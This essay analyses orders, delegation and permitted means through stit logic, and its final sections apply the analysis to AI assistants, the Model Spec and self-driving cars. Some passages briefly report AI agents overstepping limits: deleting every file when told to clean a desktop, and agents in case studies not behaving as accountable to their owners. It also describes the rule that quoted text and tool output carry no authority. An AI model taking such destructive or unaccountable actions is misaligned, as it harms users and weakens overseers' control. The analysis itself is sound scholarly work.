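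In this model, a cannot see to it that b sees to the window's being closed, even though a's authority never fails. Herzig and colleagues prove that everything valid in standard stit logic remains valid in the model, including the theorem that rules this out. They define an agent's present choice to cover attempts to change facts and powers, but not attempts to change what somebody else attempts. The model therefore represents a's power over b without making a the agent of b's act.

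An agent doesn't always need authority to get another agent to act. If agent b wants to save energy and prefers the window closed whenever the heating is on, agent a can influence b (in Lorini and Sartor's sense) to close the window by turning on the heating.

The main advantage of this logic is that a computer can feasibly check whether a formula is true in a given model. This is basically unfeasible for standard stit logic, because its models are typically infinite. Here a finite list of facts, powers and attempts determines the whole tree. The checking problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is also PSPACE-complete for van der Hoek and colleagues' logic.

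The drawback is that a single agent must bring about every change in a basic fact. If "the report is delivered" were a basic fact, h3 would be impossible, because the report is delivered there although neither a nor b alone sees to it. We would have to break the delivery down into parts, each brought about by a or b alone.

Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, objects to both of Belnap and Perloff's kinds of joint agency. On the plain account, every larger group shares in what a group does, while on the strict account no larger group does. Neither fits how we hold a gang of robbers responsible, where we may want to blame the whole gang, part of it or several parts. Troquard instead builds group agency out of acts of **successful assistance**. Agent a successfully assists b to achieve p if both of these are true:

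- a brings it about that if b tries to achieve p, then p.
- b tries to achieve p.

Suppose b needs figures from a to write the report. The report arrives by five only if a sends the figures and b tries to get it done. If a sends them while b is trying, a has successfully assisted b. Neither brought about the delivery alone, since each needed the other. In Troquard's logic, two agents bring something about together if one successfully assists the other, and larger groups need a network of such acts that includes every member.

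Assisting is different from delegating, however. If "brings it about that" means dstit, a's contribution must be able to make the difference between b's attempt failing and succeeding. A contractor who would never have tried without being asked, but who can do the job alone once asked, doesn't need such assistance. So successful assistance is a better description of an addressee who supports someone already doing the job than of one who finds someone to do it.

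### Orders to do something in person, or to have it done

Whether a can comply through b depends first on what the order is about. "Taste the soup" requires a to do the tasting, while "Have the report delivered by five" leaves open who delivers it. Some orders are worded like the first but mean something like the second. For example, people who tell a builder "Build me a house" don't expect the builder to lay every brick.

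Since stit operators do not specify how an agent guarantees a result, the difference has to come from the sentence inside the operator:

| Order to a | Stit sentence | Norman and Reed's formula |
|---|---|---|
| **"Write the report yourself"** | [a stit: a writes the report] | T<sub>a</sub>r<sup>a</sup> |
| **"Get the report written"** | [a stit: the report is written] | T<sub>a</sub>r |
| **"Have b write the report"** | none of the simple form | S<sub>a</sub>T<sub>b</sub>r |

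In this table, r is the writing of the report. The obvious stit sentence for the third order, [a stit: b writes the report], can't be true, because "b writes the report" is agentive for b. The best replacement is again a conjunction, that b writes the report and a made it more likely that b would. If the manager wants only that a ask b, the content of the order is that a sees to it that b has been asked, and a complies even if b refuses.

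Norman and Reed also show how to forbid delegation without mentioning any particular way of delegating. Suppose a manager wants the report from a because a is the best writer in the team. The order can then require a to be responsible for r and, for every other agent z, *not* to be responsible for z's being responsible for r:

T<sub>a</sub>r ∧ for every other agent z, ¬S<sub>a</sub>T<sub>z</sub>r

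A request, a bribe or a hint to a colleague would violate the second part. But agent a does not violate it if a colleague already has the same job, because a did not bring that about. A manager can also require delegation, as in "Find someone who can do the plastering properly."

The report arrives by five in every case in the last table, so an order whose content is just p is satisfied in all of them. The contribution condition gives the most natural verdicts for "Have the report delivered by five". Requiring a to see to it that p is too strict when a freely acting contractor does the work. Requiring a to be essential to a group makes the verdict depend on whether the two agents chose at the same instant. The final column applies to "Have b see to the delivery", which a satisfies only if b alone sees to it and a made this more likely.

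| What happens | a sees to it that p | a is essential to a group that sees to it that p | Contribution condition | "Write it yourself" | "Have b see to the delivery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a writes the report and delivers it** | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **a writes and schedules it, and b chooses only between e-mail and fax** | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **a passes it on at the instant b starts work (h3)** | no | yes | yes | no | no |
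| **a sends the figures b needs at the instant b tries to get it done** | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| **a asks b, who later decides to write it (k2)** | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| **a asks b, who goes fishing, and a colleague delivers a report unasked** | no | no | no | no | no |
| **a goes home ill, and a colleague delivers a report unasked** | no | no | no | no | no |

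## Which means an agentive order allows and which it rules out

An order to see to it that p restricts who must bring p about, but leaves the means to the addressee. None of the verdicts in the last table depends on how a got b to write the report. A fair fee, a bribe and a threat all count, provided they made b more likely to write it. The means don't matter when a acts alone, either.

### Five responses to one order

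At half past two, the manager tells a, "See to it that the meeting room is empty at three." A colleague, b, likes to work there and has left some papers in the room that b needs at three for a call with a client. Agent a has the only key. Let p be "the room is empty at three" and q be "b does not have the papers at three":

| a's choice | p | q | [a dstit: p] | [a dstit: q] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
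| **Takes the papers to b's desk and locks the room** | always | never | true | false |
| **Leaves the papers in the corridor and locks the room** | always | if a cleaner takes them | true | false |
| **Locks the room with the papers inside** | always | always | true | true |
| **Asks b to work elsewhere** | if b agrees | if b forgets to collect them | false | false |
| **Does nothing** | if b happens to work elsewhere | if b forgets to collect them | false | false |

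Agent a satisfies the order in the first three rows but not in the last two, even if the room is empty at three, because b's choice settled that. So an order with agentive content rules out waiting for luck or for somebody else to bring about the result.

The agentive order rules out nothing more. Whether [a dstit: p] is true depends only on which histories make p true, so what happens to the papers cannot affect it. By locking the papers in, a sees to it that p, that q and that p ∧ q, and satisfies the order as fully as by first taking them to b's desk. The contribution condition does not change this, because it compares only the chances of p. Belnap and Perloff list among their simplifications that they do not treat actions as things and say little about intention. They refer readers to the philosopher Raimo Tuomela for an approach that uses both.

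The omission matters more once the order creates an obligation. Suppose a has no time to move the papers, so that a can guarantee an empty room only by locking them in. If "a ought to" means that something is true on every ideal history, then:

- a ought to see to it that p, so on every ideal history a makes a choice that guarantees p.
- The only such choice also guarantees q.
- q is not settled, since b could collect the papers if a left the door open.
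- So a ought to see to it that q.

The manager has obliged a to keep the papers from b without mentioning them. Perhaps b has the papers on every ideal history, in which case the order creates no obligation. That may well be right, but then the ranking of histories protects b, not the content of the order.

### Why a guarantee favours locking over asking

Most people would begin by asking b to work elsewhere, yet asking does not satisfy the order. The reason is general. The following argument is an inference from the definitions, not one that Belnap and Perloff give:

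- a sees to it that p only if p is true on every history that a's choice leaves open.
- If a asks b to keep out, b can still go in, so a's choice leaves open a history on which p is false.
- So a does not see to it that p by asking, even if b agrees and keeps out.
- If a locks the door, nothing b can do makes p false, so a does see to it that p.

Whenever another free agent could defeat p, then, a satisfies the order only by making a choice after which that agent no longer can.

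In the office, this takes no more than a key. The kidnapping in Belnap and Perloff is a harsher case. Suppose somebody orders Count de Wardes (a) to see to it that Madame Bonacieux (b) does not keep her rendezvous, and he can either have her kidnapped or ask her not to go. With r for "Madame Bonacieux keeps her rendezvous", there are three possible moments at the appointed hour:

| Moment | What happened | [b astit: r] | [a astit: ¬[b astit: r]] |
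|---|---|---|---|
| **m1** | the Count had her kidnapped | false | true |
| **m2** | he asked her not to go, and she went | true | false |
| **m3** | he asked her not to go, and she stayed at home | false | false |

At m1, the witness is the moment when the Count chose the kidnapping, and m2 is the counter. The formula [a stit: ¬[b stit: r]] is therefore consistent, whereas [a stit: [b stit: r]] is not, so nothing the Count did could make it true. At m3 she stays at home, as the Count wished, but he has not satisfied the order because he left her free to go.

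The result is even odder for Madame Bonacieux, who kept d'Artagnan from following her merely by forbidding it. If somebody had ordered her to see to it that he did not follow, and the order's content had the same form as the Count's, she would not have fulfilled it by forbidding him to follow, although she would have by locking him in a cellar.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar point informally. It adopts a definition of coercion as limiting someone's *acceptable* choices to one, and adds that coercion can attract those who use it because its results are potentially more certain. But people under threat can still choose what they find unacceptable, just as M. Bonacieux could go back to his cell instead of spying on his wife. Strictly speaking, then, a threat guarantees no more than a request does, and the definitions favour removing options altogether.

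Removing options is not always coercion, either. According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), one person coerces another by threatening to replace their options with a set they regard as worse, when the person making the threat has no independent right to make that change. An assistant entitled to lock the meeting room does not coerce b by locking it. The Count has no such right, and he actually replaces the options rather than only threatening to.

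Agent a can sometimes avoid having to lock the door by first asking b to keep out and locking it only if necessary. If b agrees and leaves for the day, p is settled before a's last chance to lock the door. By the earlier test for orders about settled matters, a has then avoided the order rather than violated it. But if b only promises to keep out, p is still open. On the strict reading, a must then lock the door anyway or violate the order, even if b keeps the promise.

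### Making room for a request

Requiring only a high probability of success, as in Belnap and Perloff's example of Kitty and d'Artagnan, would allow gentler means without excluding harsher ones. Suppose b grants nine requests in ten, and the order requires only that the room is empty and that a gave this a chance of at least 0.9. Then a satisfies the order by asking, provided b agrees. But a could also satisfy it by locking the papers in, or by making an effective threat, which did not count before.

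If we lower the standard to what Broersen calls an attempt, a's choice must have at least as good a chance of success as any other. Locking the door has a better chance than asking, so the preference for removing options returns. The contribution condition avoids this because it compares a's choice only with doing nothing.

Another remedy is to give the order to a and b jointly. Under plain joint stit, they comply if b keeps out. But the pair guarantees whatever a guarantees alone, so they also comply if a locks b out. Strict joint stit excludes this because it requires that neither agent guarantees the result alone. But it also excludes the friendly case, in which b keeps out, because b can guarantee an empty room alone by doing so.

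The strict reading works if we compare plans, as with the contractor who decides later. Suppose b plans to keep out if asked and to use the room otherwise. Together, a's plan to ask and b's plan guarantee p, and neither plan does so alone. Locking still fails the test. These are the verdicts we want, but the manager now needs authority over b as well as a. If b refuses, the pair has violated the order even though a did everything possible short of using the key.

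No choice by a can satisfy an order to see to it that p while leaving b able to make p false. If a's choice guarantees p, then p is true on every history that remains, so b has no way to make it false. An order can still protect b's freedom in other matters.

We can keep b's freedom by replacing the guarantee with influence, as Lorini and Sartor define it. They start from G. E. Moore's view that people act freely if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. Other people can then determine what someone prefers without taking away the alternative. Someone could influence b to keep out by offering b a better room, but not by locking the door, because p would then be settled and b would not see to it.

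This is the best of the replies because it allows persuasion and excludes force, but it does not exclude threats. Lorini and Sartor quote Leibniz's remark that precepts "armed with power to punish and to recompense" are among the causes of action. To exclude threats, we would also have to compare b's options before and after a's choice, as *Beneficent Intelligence* does, and decide which changes a has a right to make.

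### Forbidding results, actions and means

Even an order that allows requests does nothing for the papers. The manager could add a second order, "And don't keep b's papers from b." If this is an order to refrain, its content is:

[a dstit: ¬[a dstit: q]]

Agent a can satisfy this order even if q comes about, for example by leaving the papers in the corridor, where a cleaner takes them. The manager could order a to prevent q instead, or to leave b with a choice that would make sure of getting the papers:

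[a dstit: ¬q]

[a dstit: at the next moment, ◇[b cstit: ¬q]]

The table shows which choices satisfy each of these orders, assuming that b could not be sure of reaching the corridor before the cleaner:

| a's choice | Refrains from q | Prevents q | Leaves b able to get the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers to b's desk, room locked** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Papers in the corridor, room locked** | yes | no | no |
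| **Papers locked in** | no | no | no |
| **Asks b to work elsewhere** | yes | no | yes |
| **Does nothing** | yes | no | yes |

Prevention is too demanding, since it makes a responsible for b's forgetfulness. The last column separates the cases most sensibly. It rules out the corridor, where a takes a risk with somebody else's papers, but allows the case where b forgets them. It would not protect b against threats, though, because b would still have the option that a had threatened to punish.

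Each of the three added orders can conflict with the original one. If a can guarantee an empty room only by locking the papers in, no ideal history satisfies both orders, so the manager cannot create both obligations. This is better than silently obliging a to keep the papers from b, because a now has a reason to ask the manager which order matters more.

These orders all concern results. A manager can also forbid an action whatever its result, or forbid it only as a means to some end. *A Decidable Multi-Agent Logic for Reasoning about Actions, Instruments, and Norms*, by van Berkel, Lyon and Olivieri, covers prohibitions of the last kind, with insider trading as the example. The law forbids people to use non-public information to make a profit on the stock market, but it does not forbid either using the information or making a profit there in itself.

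In their logic, v means that a has violated a norm and d means that a has just performed an action of a certain type. Here □ and ◇ stand for "in every possible next state" and "in at least one":

| What a must not do | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Bring about the result q** | □(q → v) ∧ ◇q |
| **Perform the action d** | □(d → v) ∧ ◇d |
| **Use d as a means to q** | □((d ∧ q) → v) ∧ ◇(d ∧ q), and a can either avoid d or do something that guarantees ¬q |

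With the third definition, the manager can allow *a* to lock the room but forbid *a* to keep the papers from *b* by locking it. The action need not guarantee the result, since Van Berkel and colleagues want a trader who profits from inside information by accident to count as a violator. So the prohibition covers some harms that *a* merely risks. If *a* leaves the papers in the corridor and locks the room, *a* violates the prohibition if the cleaner takes them but not if the cleaner doesn't come, though *a* has taken the same risk in both cases.

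The formula also covers too much. An agent violates it whenever the action and the result occur together, even if the action does not lead to the result. A trader who uses secret information about one company and makes an unrelated profit on another would violate it. Like any rule that names an action, it also leaves open other ways to get the same result. A manager who forbids a from locking the door has not forbidden a from wedging a cabinet against it.

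Other obligations require a particular means. In van Berkel and colleagues' hospital example, a surgeon must use a scalpel to make a necessary incision. This does not oblige the surgeon to use scalpels for other purposes, or to make the incision by whatever means are available. Under such an obligation, the action must guarantee the result, because the logic is not meant to commit people to outcomes they can't control.

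Rules about means can also conflict in the same example. Hospital staff must promote the patient's health, and anyone who breaches hygiene, for instance through a self-inflicted wound, must leave the operating room at once. A nurse suffers such a wound just before making an incision the patient needs. Van Berkel and colleagues prove that the rules then require the nurse both to leave and to stay.

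None of these definitions distinguishes a harm that a uses to bring about p from one that merely accompanies p. Suppose a fills the lock with glue. The ruined lock keeps the room empty, but the papers trapped inside contribute nothing to that. The two harms look the same in stit logic because a's choice guarantees both. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) counts one effect as a mere side effect of achieving another if we could remove the things involved in the first and still achieve the second. The room would still be empty without the papers, so b's loss of them is a side effect. The damage to the lock is a means, because b could walk in if the glued lock were removed.

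The doctrine in that title comes from Catholic theology. It forbids using a harm as a means to a good, but can tolerate the harm as a side effect if the good outweighs it. A strict version can go wrong, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) shows with a "smart home" example. The house is dark and dangerous, and the people inside can find their way out only if the lights are on. Having the lights on has a value of −1 and getting everyone to safety has a value of 10. The doctrine still forbids the home to turn on the lights, because having them on is a means to safety with a negative value. A limit on harmful means therefore needs a threshold below which a harm does not count.

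### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

A manager who says "You may do anything that doesn't harm b" may or may not be permitting actions that *might* harm b. Shi (2024) distinguishes the two readings in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*. An action **ensures** a result if the result follows whatever everyone else does, and **admits** it if the result is still possible. In Shi's example, a new factory will dump a pollutant into a river. A factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams a day, and a total of more than 100 grams kills the fish. The new factory ensures that the fish survive if it dumps up to 40 grams. If it dumps more than 40 but no more than 100 grams, it only admits their survival.

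Combining this distinction with two senses of "may" gives four kinds of permission. In the formulas, k means that a's present choice is permitted, [a xstit: p] means that the choice guarantees p at the next moment, and □ again means "settled":

| Permission | Formula | For p = "the fish survive" |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, to ensure:** every choice that ensures p is permitted | □([a xstit: p] → k) | any amount up to 40 grams is allowed |
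| **Strong, to admit:** every choice that admits p is permitted | □(¬[a xstit: ¬p] → k) | any amount up to 100 grams is allowed |
| **Weak, to ensure:** some permitted choice ensures p | ◇(k ∧ [a xstit: p]) | a contract demands at least 30 grams, and 35 would be safe |
| **Weak, to admit:** some permitted choice admits p | ◇(k ∧ ¬[a xstit: ¬p]) | a contract demands at least 50 grams, and the fish may still survive |

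Shi proves that none of the four can be defined in terms of the other three when there are at least two agents. A regulation that lets the factory dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could express either of the strong permissions, which differ by 60 grams a day in how much they allow the factory to dump.

An order to see to it that the room is empty does not authorise every way of emptying it. Suppose a choice is permitted if at least one ideal history belongs to it. On some ideal history, a makes a choice that guarantees p, so the order implies the *weak* permission to ensure p (some choice that guarantees p is permitted), but not the *strong* one (every such choice is permitted). Locking the papers in would satisfy the order, but it may still be impermissible, unless it is the only choice that guarantees p.

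A manager who says "Do whatever it takes" gives the strong permission, which allows every choice that ensures p. It therefore also allows every choice that ensures both p and q, however bad q is.

We can also use Shi's operators to state limits, by denying a weak permission for the harm:

- No permitted choice ensures q.
- No permitted choice admits q.

The first limit allows a to leave the papers in the corridor and the factory to dump up to 100 grams. The second rules out any risk, so a has to take the papers to b's desk and the factory can dump at most 40 grams. The second limit cannot always be imposed, because Shi assumes that every agent has at least one permitted action. If the upstream factory could kill the fish by itself, the fish might die whatever the new factory did, so the second limit would leave the new factory with no permitted action.

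Neither limit distinguishes a small risk from a large one. The first allows both 41 and 99 grams, while the second forbids both. Shi's permissions also apply to one step at a time, and Shi leaves longer sequences for future work. But a natural limit for the meeting room, "Lock it only if b has refused to keep out", spans two steps.

### Judging means by how well they work

Logicians have also studied how agents choose among permitted means. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) builds on von Wright's work and rates actions by experience. An action is an instrument for a purpose if it has led to the result for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so again. It is excellent if it has always worked. The paper compares instruments by the share of trials in which they worked. It also sets a minimum number of trials, so that an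 action that worked on its only trial does not rank above one that worked 999 times out of 1,000.

The informal definition is more favourable to requests than stit is. If b has usually kept out when asked, asking is a good instrument for emptying the room. The formal definition, however, requires a past occasion on which the action *would have guaranteed* the result in every possible next state. Since b could always have refused, asking never met this requirement, so a request that b has granted fifty times is not an instrument under the formal definition. The informal definition is the better guide to carrying out orders.

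The ratings also leave out side effects. Van Berkel and colleagues distinguish a *poor* instrument, which does not serve its purpose well, from a *bad* one, which may serve it well but has undesirable side effects, as when one opens a parcel with a stolen knife. Their logic formalises only the first. It can account for a side effect if the agent makes avoiding it part of the purpose. For example, cutting a parcel open with a knife may guarantee that it is open but not that it is undamaged, so the knife does worse if the purpose is an open, undamaged parcel. The purpose can even be that another agent, such as b, is able to do something, such as collect the papers. But the agent has to think of each of these things in advance, just as the manager did.

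*A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) replaces past experience with causal reasoning, and counts an action as obligatory if it is the best way to achieve a goal. One example is what Max ought to do if he is to evade arrest. Such an obligation comes from the goal alone, whether or not the goal is good, so any limits on the means would have to come from another source.

To weigh a risk we need both its probability and the size of the harm. The belief-based obligations of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use both. Suppose an empty room is worth 10 and b's going without the papers is worth −20. Agent a believes that a cleaner takes papers from the corridor one time in ten, and that b grants nine requests in ten and then remembers to collect the papers. There is no time to go to b's desk:

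| a's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| **Leaves the papers in the corridor and locks the room** | 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 |
| **Locks the papers in** | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| **Asks b to work elsewhere** | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

If doing nothing is worth less than 9, a ought to ask, even though only locking the room would guarantee that it is empty. But if b's going without the papers were worth −5, leaving them in the corridor would be worth 9.5, and a ought to do that instead. The order "See to it that the meeting room is empty at three" doesn't include any of these numbers, so a has to find them elsewhere.

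## AI systems as addressees and as go-betweens

Every addressee so far has been a person, but a user can also give the order "Have the report delivered by five" to an AI assistant. The assistant might write the report itself, start another program or hire a person. Whether it has obeyed the order depends partly on whether it can see to anything at all.

### Whether a machine can be an agent

Belnap set aside most computer science work on actions, partly because it uses "action" in a wide sense that covers programs and starter motors. He thought it arguable that these are things agents see to, rather than agents themselves, as when somebody sees to it that a starter engages or a program runs. He admitted that many people find this implausible. He once asked a lecturer on parallel processing whether the words "actor" and "agent" were more than an idle metaphor, and the lecturer was aghast that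 he needed to ask.

Belnap's definitions don't exclude machines, however, because they require an agent to have choices but not beliefs or aims about the result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, therefore apply the stit operator to a self-driving car. They distinguish "The car will change lanes", which is true even if the car skids into the next lane, from "The car sees to it that it changes lanes", which requires the car to ensure the change. For them, a system can be the subject of a stit sentence if its model includes a set of actions for it at each moment.

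Other definitions of an agent use different tests. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from the idea that agents would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions influenced the world differently. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira 2026) requires perception, intent, constraint, feedback and some weighing of what matters in the situation. Both tests concern how a system is organised, so a system could pass them and still have only one possible response at each moment, which would give it no agency in Belnap's sense.

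### Open futures, sampling and copies

Belnap presents the branching tree as objective metaphysics, so its branches are real possibilities and not just gaps in our knowledge. If an assistant's program and the message it receives fully determine its response, then once the message has arrived, the assistant has only a vacuous choice, like someone asleep. It therefore never sees to anything in the dstit or astit sense. Determinism would have the same consequence for people.

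Language models usually produce text by sampling, picking each word or part of a word at random according to probabilities that the model computes. Sampling doesn't settle whether an assistant makes choices in Belnap's sense. Ordinary software samples with a pseudo-random generator, whose output follows from a starting number. If that number is fixed before the message arrives, so is the response. A truly random physical source would leave several histories open, but the assistant would not necessarily be choosing between them. A roulette wheel may also leave several histories open, and nobody thinks that it chooses. Indeterminism is necessary for agency in Belnap's sense, but it isn't sufficient. Xu's requirement that a choice be "exclusively up to the agent" would exclude the wheel, but it doesn't determine what is up to a language model.

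Engineers avoid the problem by making the choices part of a model. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start with the actions available to a machine in each state. A policy then picks exactly one action per state, which leaves a process with chance but no choice. The machine therefore has several available actions while its designers compare policies, but only one at each moment once it follows a policy. The modelled choices show what the designers could have made the machine do, which may differ from what the machine itself could have done. Makarova and Abbas also leave out policies that sample their actions, as language models do.

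Copying causes a further difficulty, because Belnap postulates that agents neither split nor merge, but an assistant may be able to start a second copy of itself and give it the job. If the copy is a different agent, the assistant cannot see to it that the copy sees to the report. If they are the same agent, the iteration principle applies, and an assistant that sees to the report also sees to it that it sees to the report. The formalism allows either description, since Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model a set of agents by combining their automata into one larger automaton. We therefore have to decide whether the assistant and its copy are one agent or two before we can ask whether the assistant has delegated anything.

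### A user, an assistant and a hired person

Let u be the user, a the AI assistant and b a person whom a can hire, with p again for "the report is delivered by five". Suppose u gives a the order and the report arrives. The table shows who sees to it that p, in the dstit sense, on three views of a. On the first, a makes its own choice after receiving the order. On the other two, a is an instrument, whose response to the order is settled on the second view and a matter of chance on the third.

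| What happens | a is an agent | a's response is settled | a's response is a matter of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a writes the report and sends it over a reliable line** | a | u | nobody |
| **a starts a program that is certain to write and send it** | a | u | nobody |
| **a hires b, who could refuse but writes and delivers it** | b | b | b |

In the second column, a is a reliable instrument for u, like a courier's van for the person who loads it. In the third, u is like the archer, because the order made p likely but did not guarantee it. The last row is the same in every column because b makes the last free choice. If a handed the job to a second AI system instead of b, that system would take b's place in the table if it is an agent, and the program's place if its response is settled.

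If a is an agent, "Did it do as told?" has the same answers as for a human assistant. In the first two rows, a saw to the delivery. In the last row it didn't, though it satisfies the contribution condition, because hiring b made the delivery more likely than doing nothing would have.

If a is an instrument, it can't satisfy an order with agentive content, because it never sees to anything. It can't disobey in the ordinary sense either. By Karpov's theorem, anyone who receives an order can refrain from carrying it out, but a system with only vacuous choices can't refrain from anything. So the user has created no obligation, and the sensible question is whether the assistant worked.

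The user's own compliance depends much less on what a is. If a manager had given u the order first, u would satisfy the contribution condition in all nine cases by instructing a. But if the order required u to see to it that p, u would comply only in the two cases where the table lists u. This is another reason to prefer the contribution condition, since a manager shouldn't have to settle whether software makes free choices to know whether an employee got the report delivered.

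### People and agents in longer chains

Whether an AI system counts as an agent or an instrument also matters in law and ethics. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), the "instrumental theory" holds a human operator responsible when a machine such as a car works as specified, but it fails for autonomous AI systems that may have no human operator. The paper suggests finding ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable.

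*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is harder to say who is responsible for a harm when AI agents can hire people for tasks. It also notes that the developer is a third party to the relationship between the user and the AI agent. Stit does little to settle who is responsible, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose b delivers a sealed parcel without knowing that its contents will damage the recipient's office. If the delivery guarantees the damage, b sees to the damage, even though b may know less about it than anyone else in the chain. But b doesn't *knowingly* see to it, in the sense of Horty and Pacuit's kstit operator, because b cannot tell this parcel from a harmless one.

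*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies of AI agents that have owners but also deal with other people. Those people often treated the owner as responsible, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owner. In the first case study, the request came from a non-owner, which raises the question of whether that person is at fault. Stit theory can only identify who guaranteed the result. If the AI agent was an instrument with a settled response, the non-owner guaranteed it. If the AI agent made a choice of its own, the AI agent guaranteed it. In either case, the owner does not see to the result merely by owning the agent.

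*Agents of Chaos* finds that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a chain of responsibility through many AI agents may have no unique end. This is compatible with Chellas's proof that a result has at most one witness. The proof doesn't show who is responsible, and a chain of fallible systems may contain no single agent who guaranteed the result.

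Ferreira assigns responsibility by role instead. The *principal* is the one on whose behalf an agent acts, the *delegator* assigns a particular task, and the *owner* keeps the system running and can shut it down. These can be different parties, as when a vendor runs an agent that acts for a customer. If the agent passes part of the job to another system, the agent is the delegator of that part, but the principal stays the same. The agent is answerable to the principal as long as it has a *mandate*, an authorisation that the principal can revoke. Without a mandate, the owner is responsible. Ferreira's account is theoretical and includes no experiments, but it covers something that stit theory leaves out, since stit theory doesn't represent authority or whom an agent acts for.

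### What developers tell their systems to do

The *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, intends its models to behave. It calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", but most of the document consists of instructions addressed to the assistant. Under the restricted complement thesis, only an agent could satisfy these instructions. OpenAI can reply that "tool" describes what the assistant is for, and that it writes instructions because they affect what the models do. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the assistant makes choices.

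OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules come first, then *system* rules (set by OpenAI), then instructions from an application's *developer*, then those from the *user*, and last *guidelines*, which the context can override. Karpov's subscripts can represent obligations towards several superiors, but they do not specify which superior prevails, as OpenAI's ranking does. Quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. So if b replies to the assistant's e-mail with "Send the draft to my colleague too", the reply does not by itself oblige the assistant to do so.

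Some of the rules concern outcomes and others the system's own conduct:

| Rule, in short | What it is about | Nearest stit reading |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI will not allow certain uses of its models, such as manipulation** | what other people do | OpenAI sees to it that users do not see to the harm |
| **The assistant must avoid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks** | its own conduct | the assistant refrains from a class of actions |
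| **It should follow instructions that no higher authority overrides** | either, depending on the instruction | the content of the instruction |
| **It should control side effects** | outcomes | the assistant's choice does not lead to a harm |
| **It should take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an e-mail** | the manner of its conduct | none |

The first rule has the form [a stit: ¬[b stit: q]]. Statements of this form can be true, as in the example of the Count who prevents a rendezvous. The rule places a duty on the company, not the assistant. The second rule is stricter than a rule against guaranteeing a catastrophe, because it covers behaviour that only *could* contribute to one. It also needs an account of what counts as contributing, since almost any action leaves open a history on which somebody else causes a catastrophe.

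If two root rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction. This works for prohibitions on conduct, which an agent can normally obey by doing nothing, but not for a duty to prevent an outcome. The default therefore suits root rules, which OpenAI says are mostly prohibitive. Like the contribution condition, it assumes we can tell which option counts as doing nothing.

OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop". If the content of the order is only that the assistant sees to it that the desktop is clear, deleting the files satisfies it, just as locking in a colleague's papers satisfied the order to empty the meeting room. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate, so the protection for the files comes from outside the literal content of the order.

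In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects the assistant to fill in missing details while controlling effects on the real world. Like an agentive order, this leaves the means to the addressee, but it adds a limit on outcomes. OpenAI also wants the assistant to make clear when an instruction is impossible to fulfil, much as a human assistant might reply that somebody has already delivered the report. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises, and clarity about capabilities and limits.

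*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its AI system, Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The aim is broader than having Claude bring about particular results, since it also covers Claude's own character and conduct.

### Proving what follows and checking what a machine ought to do

Some researchers have put logics of this kind into software. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that Yuko Murakami in 2004, and Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello in 2005, each developed a proof system for a simplified version of Horty's logic of obligation. Such a system determines whether some obligations follow from others. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) includes code that represents a stit operator and obligations for particular agents in a proof assistant, a program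 that checks formal proofs. The code introduces the operator as a basic symbol and includes the principle that whatever an agent sees to is true.

A proof about obligations doesn't show whether a particular machine has them. For that, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use **model checking**, in which an algorithm tests whether a formula is true of a given model. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) contains their first version. The model is a *stit automaton*, a diagram of states and actions with a numerical weight on each step. Running the automaton in every possible way produces a stit tree. An agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal choices guarantee, as in Horty's account, so the 2021 algorithm works in three steps:

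- For each action available at the start, it computes the best and worst values that could follow.
- It discards an action if another action's worst value is higher than this action's best.
- It checks whether every remaining action guarantees the required result.

The cost grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but only about in proportion to the size of the automaton.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied this to a published controller for driving on a highway. They confirmed that the car could enter the highway, could reach the exit within four steps and had at least one future without a collision. But the car had no obligation to see to it that it never collided, except in a state where it had safely given up entering. A reckless driver could always hit it, so no action guaranteed safety. The car still had no such obligation when they compared only futures without a collision,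 because it could not ensure such a future alone. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then added a second car's actions to the automaton and gave yielding a high weight. At one state, the first car had an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights to favour not yielding, that obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. The algorithm therefore checks what follows from the designer's values, but not whether those values are good. It also does not check whether the car meets its obligations, since they distinguish having an obligation from meeting it.

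### Translating traffic rules

They also formalised some of the rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. One is "Do not hit someone from behind." With k for "the car hits the one ahead", they offer an outcome version and a conduct version:

O[a cstit: ¬k]
O[a cstit: ¬[a dstit: k]]

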